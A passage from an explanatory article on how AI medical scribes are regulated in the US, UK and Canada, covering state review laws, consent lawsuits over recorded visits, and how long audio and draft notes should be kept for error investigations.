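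A scribe that suggests diagnoses would instead need the exclusion for clinical decision support. To qualify, software must not analyze medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. Evidence links could help a scribe meet this last condition by showing the doctor which remarks led to "cough probably due to lisinopril". The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so an app that recommended treatment directly to patients wouldn't qualify.

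In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance slightly to allow some software to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Under the revised guidance, the FDA may also choose not to enforce device rules against, for example, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, if a professional reviews the result and the software meets the other conditions. The MHRA treats a product that drafts a report and suggests diagnoses as a device, at least when it shows little of its reasoning, so the same scribe could need certification in the UK but not in the US.

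The FDA has not clarified the regulatory status of the full range of documentation tools. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper that proposes ranking the risk of generative AI by how strongly the software directs an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions are devices. Formal guidance could take years. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026.

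Some states have made review a legal duty. Rhode Island's law, which took effect in June 2026, requires providers who use AI to document visits to notify patients and review the documentation for accuracy. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) counts 43 words in the operative section. The law doesn't define a review, so a quick skim might satisfy it.

Texas adopted a similar duty in 2025 through Senate Bill 1188, which requires a practitioner who uses AI to review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. It is uncertain whether this covers a scribe that only writes notes. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill refers to AI used "for diagnostic or other purposes", which would include scribes. But *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the Texas malpractice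 insurer TMLT, describes the conditions as applying to AI in a diagnostic capacity. The bill requires practitioners to tell patients about AI only when they use it for diagnosis. Practitioners who break the rules face fines, and repeat offenders can lose their licenses.

These laws make the signer's responsibility clearer without adding to the vendor's. If a Texas doctor signs a note with the wrong losartan dose without reading it, the patient's lawyer can point to a broken statute as well as a breach of the standard of care. None of the provisions described here requires the vendor to show that its notes are accurate.

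| | England | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an ordinary scribe a medical device? | No, under the July 2026 guidance | Probably not | Generally not |
| Who vets the product? | Local NHS organizations, using evidence from suppliers | Mainly the hospital or practice that buys it | Provincial and national purchasing programs, or the clinician who buys elsewhere |
| Must the clinician review the note? | Yes, under NHS guidance | By law in some states | Ontario has guidelines but requires no confirmation |

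### Consent and the Sharp HealthCare case

A scribe can also create legal trouble by recording the patient. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent. Jose Saucedo is suing Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, alleging that a clinic used Abridge's scribe to record his July 2025 appointment without his consent. He learned of the recording from his visit notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

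KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges Sharp falsely documented patients' consent. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. If the allegation is true, the line about consent is an unusual kind of fabrication because it protects the clinic. A template could produce such a line by adding the same text to every note, whether or not the patient consented. A doctor is well placed to catch the error because she knows whether she asked for consent.

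Saucedo's lawyer wants the case to proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients. The suit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to a report on ArcaMax, so a claim covering thousands of visits could cost far more than a malpractice case over one wrong dose. In April 2026, patients filed a similar proposed class action in federal court against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California systems that used Abridge, TechTarget reports. Both suits are against the health systems that deployed the scribe, so a hospital can face a claim even if every note is accurate.

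Other states require less. Since August 1, 2026, Louisiana has required health professionals to tell patients aloud before recording any part of a visit that AI will transcribe. The original bill would have required the patient's consent and made clinicians continue without the scribe if the patient refused, but legislators removed both provisions, according to *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. The law also protects professionals from civil liability unless they commit gross negligence or willful misconduct, though the firm warns them not to treat this as complete protection.

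Senator Pamela Lauria, who sponsored the Rhode Island legislation, said in a General Assembly press release that patients would be able to opt out, but the operative text mentions only notice and review. State policies rarely address scribes that record visits, according to an American Medical Association finding reported by the urgent-care journal JUCM, so older laws on recording conversations still apply.

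Telling patients about a scribe does little good if they can't refuse it. At the C.D. Howe meeting, one participant described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked not to have a scribe. NHS England advises clinics to tell patients beforehand what they will record, who will use it and how they will store it, and to give patients a chance to object.

### Keeping the audio and the drafts

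A dispute over a note is much easier to settle if the recording still exists, but vendors may delete it after a month, as Abridge did in the Hawaii pilot. In the Sharp case, the clinic allegedly told Saucedo that his audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and that the clinic couldn't remove it sooner. That detail comes from *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a guide by Glacis, which sells AI products, so it needs confirming against court documents. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long a supplier keeps audio, transcripts, records of users' actions and final documents, but it sets no retention periods.

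Patients can have good reasons to want the audio deleted or kept. Someone recorded without consent may want it deleted at once. The English patient whose record wrongly included an instruction to continue Prozac would have wanted it kept, because it could prove that the doctor never mentioned the drug.

Investigators need the draft as well as the audio to work out who made a mistake. The table shows what they could conclude about the losartan note in four situations.

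| Audio | Draft | Signed note | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg | The software made the error and the doctor missed it |
| 50 mg | 50 mg | 100 mg | The doctor introduced the error while editing |
| 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg | The doctor misspoke, or meant 100 mg |
| Deleted | Deleted | 100 mg | Nobody can tell |

In the last case, the only surviving evidence is a wrong note signed by the doctor. Deletion therefore tends to leave the doctor with the blame, whatever share the contract assigns to the vendor. It can also hurt a doctor who did nothing wrong during the visit. If she told a patient to call urgently about sudden weight gain and the scribe left this out, the signed note suggests she never gave the warning.

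Keeping everything forever would create a large store of intimate conversations that hackers could steal and lawyers could demand. Clinics would also have to handle more subject access requests, in which people ask for the data held about them. A compromise is to keep the draft and a log of the doctor's changes for as long as the note, and to delete the audio sooner. The draft contains much the same information as the note, so keeping it adds little privacy risk. An investigator could also use it to tell apart the cases in the first two rows of the table, if the doctor remembered the dose she had prescribed.

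An instruction that the draft omitted can't be recovered from the draft, so the audio should be kept at least until the patient has had a fair chance to read the note. Thirty days may be enough for a patient who reads it on the evening of the visit, but it is too short for the woman with the cough if she first opens her notes at her next appointment, six weeks later, to find out why nobody has called about her blood test.
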